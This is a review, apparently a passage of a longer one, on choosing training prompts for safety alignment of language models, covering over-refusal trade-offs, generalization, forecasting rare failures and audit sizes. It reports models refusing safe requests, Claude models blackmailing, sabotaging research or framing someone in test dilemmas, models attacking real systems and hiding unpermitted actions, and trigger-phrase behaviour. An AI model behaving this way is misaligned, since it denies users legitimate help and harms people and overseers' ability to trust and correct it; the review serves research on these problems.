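| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

For the Qwen3 models, imitating safe answers removed most of the error without any reinforcement learning. For the DeepSeek models, GRPO did better than imitation, and combining the two did better than either alone. After GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's remaining errors were mostly refusals of safe requests. It refused 25.6% of the safe requests in XSTest, compared with 0.4% both before training and with Beacon. On HarmBench, one of the benchmarks of harmful requests, it gave slightly fewer harmful answers with GRPO than with Beacon.

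The contribution of the safe answers within Beacon is less certain. On Qwen3-8B, removing them raised the error from 1.9% to 4.7%, still far below GRPO's 15.5%. The figures for these partial versions are also hard to reconcile with the main results. One version has an average error of 2.4% but refuses 14.4% of XSTest's safe requests, which alone would add 3.6 points to an average of four error rates. Three remedies for silent groups from other work left the error at 16.1% to 16.5%, so getting some update from a silent group is not enough by itself.

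In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 direct harmful requests, which the model nearly always refused, and about 800 disguised ones, which it nearly always answered, so both sets gave too little signal. GRPO still raised refusals of the disguised requests from 0% to 48%, so some groups of responses must have contained both refusals and answers. They then fine-tuned the model on its own best refusals, and used another model to write a refusal where it had produced none. On five kinds of attack absent from training, a combined score for how specific and convincing the harmful answers were fell by 43% on average.

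They left harmless requests out of the GRPO stage because the model already handled them well overall, so these requests would have given almost no gradient. They added ordinary harmless requests back in the fine-tuning stage, and the final model refused none of 100 such requests in a test. But it did much worse on safe requests that resemble harmful ones, answering only 44.4% of the 250 in XSTest. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and stories. Fiction was also a common disguise in the harmful training requests. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

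### Safety is more than one ability

Models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 items. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability estimates, and then looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain those estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance among 134 models with complete data, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

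| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Ability estimates from this benchmark correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with those from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so a model can improve on those two while getting worse on OR-Bench-Hard. The factor names are less certain than the correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe them as summaries of which benchmarks group together, and can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

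Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. If those values also applied within a training run, two prompts with the same pass rate could differ tenfold in their GRPO updates and a hundredfold in their information. But high estimates are partly due to luck. When the researchers used half of the models to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction that shrinks extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

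These results suggest that selecting only contested refusal prompts risks making the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose that a single ability, strictness, controls two kinds of prompt, with a discrimination of 1 for harmful requests and −1 for similar-looking harmless ones. At the start, the model refuses harmful requests half the time and answers harmless ones 99.9% of the time. A trainer who keeps only contested prompts trains on the harmful requests alone. By the time the model refuses 99% of them, it answers only 91% of the harmless ones. If the trainer instead keeps equal numbers of both kinds, failures on the harmless prompts counteract the increase in strictness, and training settles with both pass rates near 97%.

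The calculation rules out the best outcome, in which the model learns to tell the two kinds of request apart. But Beacon's results show that this is possible, since both of its Qwen3 models gave few harmful answers and refused only 1.2% of XSTest's safe requests. A correlation across finished models reflects how their developers trained them, so it doesn't determine the effect of a single update.

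Predictions about the other two factors are even weaker. Contextual harm might improve along with strictness, because the two are positively correlated. Truthfulness might not change, but its correlation of 0.01 with strictness across models does not guarantee that refusal training won't affect it. If nearly all the selected prompts are about refusals, the model also gets little training in truthfulness.

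### Does the behaviour carry over to new situations?

A trainer can never include every situation in which a rule applies, so the model must apply what it learned on the training prompts elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples:

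| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model acts well | 15% |
| The same kind, with more reasoning about ethics | 3% |
| The same kind with reasoning, about three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | about 1% |

The second and third sets contain equally good actions, so a reward of 1 for acting well and 0 for acting badly would score them the same, as would a filter on pass rates. Yet the model learned much more from one than from the other. The advice set was the least like the test and contained only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the set in the row above. It also gave the best overall result in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas close to the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Such training is risky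 because it hides a problem without removing it.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of prompts. To build the advice set, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, little better than with no training. A method that only selects prompts can't improve the answers this way, because the model learns from whatever answers it gives.

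Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though the team reports similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. One reinforcement learning experiment gives direct evidence that variety helps. The team took chat prompts from its safety training, most of which contained a harmful request or an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. It kept the user's message unchanged but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. With these additions, performance on the dilemmas improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

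A model's earlier training also affects how it generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were supposed to have, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models could then end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. One model may therefore learn a general principle from the same contested prompt that gives another a narrow habit.

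More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

This work shows that a rising pass rate on the training prompts is weak evidence of reliable behaviour elsewhere. It can't show that selection makes generalization worse, because none of it compares contested prompts with other prompts.

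### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Even if failures are too rare to appear in a test, a developer can measure how likely they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate an elicitation probability for each prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If that chance is one in a million, eight rollouts will almost certainly show no failure, but the developer can detect the risk without sampling by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

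The method then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. In the experiments, −log Q(n) fell roughly as a power of n. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in n, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will fail about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. (The actual method fits its line to the ten highest values, not to two points.)

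Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found much worse results on real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They prove that the forecast can fail badly when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because common prompts may provide little information about the rare kind. They propose fine-tuning the model until its riskiest prompts follow the forecast line. In two artificial settings,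 this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real safety.

Selecting test prompts by pass rate could make such a forecast too high or too low. If a developer keeps the 1,000 riskiest prompts out of 10,000, the method treats the worst prompt as one in 1,000 when it is one in 10,000, so the forecast is too high. If the filter also removes prompts that the model always fails, the highest values disappear and the forecast can be far too low.

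### Selection or coverage?

The best argument for selection is that it concentrates training on prompts where the model behaves inconsistently. On a contested prompt, the model already behaves as intended some of the time, so GRPO can reinforce the good answers. When failures cluster on a few prompts, selection also finds those prompts much faster than random sampling does. The argument depends on a clear rule and a sound grader, since ambiguous rules and exploitable graders also produce contested prompts.

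Coverage matters partly because training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on others. A category can look solved at first and become unreliable later, as may have happened with *CHASE*'s harmless requests in fictional settings. Selection is also limited to the prompts the trainer has collected. If none of them are requests made through a software tool, no filter can find the model's failures on such requests.

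Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, show that a trainer can use difficulty without giving up coverage. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a given safe answer to a given unsafe one, so the model can learn even from a prompt it always fails. They sorted the examples from easy to hard and trained on all of them in three stages. On three benchmarks outside the training data, harmful answers fell to 9.9% on average, compared with 23.5% when the same examples came in random order.

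They also divided the test prompts by how often their type of harm appeared in training. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts.

| Types of harm | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Both groups improved by about three quarters in relative terms, though Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the rare types improved by more percentage points. The rare types still failed more often afterwards, so a better order did not make up for thin coverage. The method also updates its reference model between stages, which accounts for some of the gain.

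On this evidence, pass rates are a reasonable guide to how many rollouts each prompt should get. But they don't measure how much harm a failure would do or whether the behaviour will hold up in new settings, so they are a poor guide to which behaviours and situations belong in the training pool.

### Practices that follow

Of the protections against drift, reviewing solved prompts takes the least compute. ReMind, the review queue for mastered prompts, raised benchmark accuracy with reviews that made up about 2% of training, but that experiment did not test rules of behaviour. One group of eight rollouts is too small to review behaviour. If a failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, eight rollouts have only about an 8% chance of including a failure. One rollout on each of 300 solved prompts would produce about three failures, compared with 0.3 before the rise.

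Setting a quota for each behaviour keeps one aim from crowding out another. A quota for refusing harmful requests should come with one for answering harmless requests that look similar, in the same styles and settings. The negative correlations between safety benchmarks support this pairing. A result from Beacon also supports it: adding the separate reward and the KL penalty for harmless prompts lowered refusals of safe requests from 14.4% to 1.2%. Neither finding is a direct test of quotas. As with quotas for reasoning topics, the trainer should count mixed groups as well as prompts.

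For cases the model always gets wrong, the evidence for training on explicit examples is stronger in safety than in mathematics. Worked solutions did little for mathematics problems that a model could not learn. But refusals are easy to write, and most models already refuse some requests, so an example mainly has to show when to refuse. This may explain why given or selected refusals helped in ThinkSafe, Beacon and *CHASE*. In the work on Claude, examples of good actions alone changed little, so examples should include good reasons too. Examples can also teach too broad a rule, so the set should include similar requests that the model ought to answer.

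An audit needs a sample of prompts that have not been filtered by pass rate or used to train the model. About 3,000 attempts without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That is fewer than the 4,096 rollouts in a single training batch of 512 groups of eight. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Standard benchmarks are much too small for this. Beacon's Qwen3-4B model gave no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but the steps between reported scores imply that the test used only about 313 prompts, so the true rate could still be almost 1%.

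Grading is a larger problem than the number of rollouts. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 3,000 rollouts will produce about 30 false alarms alongside perhaps three real failures, and a person has to read all the flagged answers. Someone should also read a sample of the answers that passed, because the grader may miss failures.

Short adaptive tests are useful between full audits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items could estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. A trainer could run such a test on every checkpoint to see whether strictness or truthfulness is drifting. But ten items are too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

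The same researchers also used a statistic called person fit, which flags a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones. They instructed models to be unusually cautious either in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. Person fit flagged 90% of the models that were cautious in one category, 97% of those that were cautious after a trigger phrase, and 10% of ordinary models. It might also flag a checkpoint with a new weakness in one area, but the experiment did not test that.

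The audit sample should resemble the situations in which people will use the model, and developers should add new kinds of prompt as they appear in use. A random sample of last year's conversations would contain few of the tasks that people have only recently begun giving AI agents, so developers could learn little about failures on those tasks from a clean audit or a forecast based on that sample.
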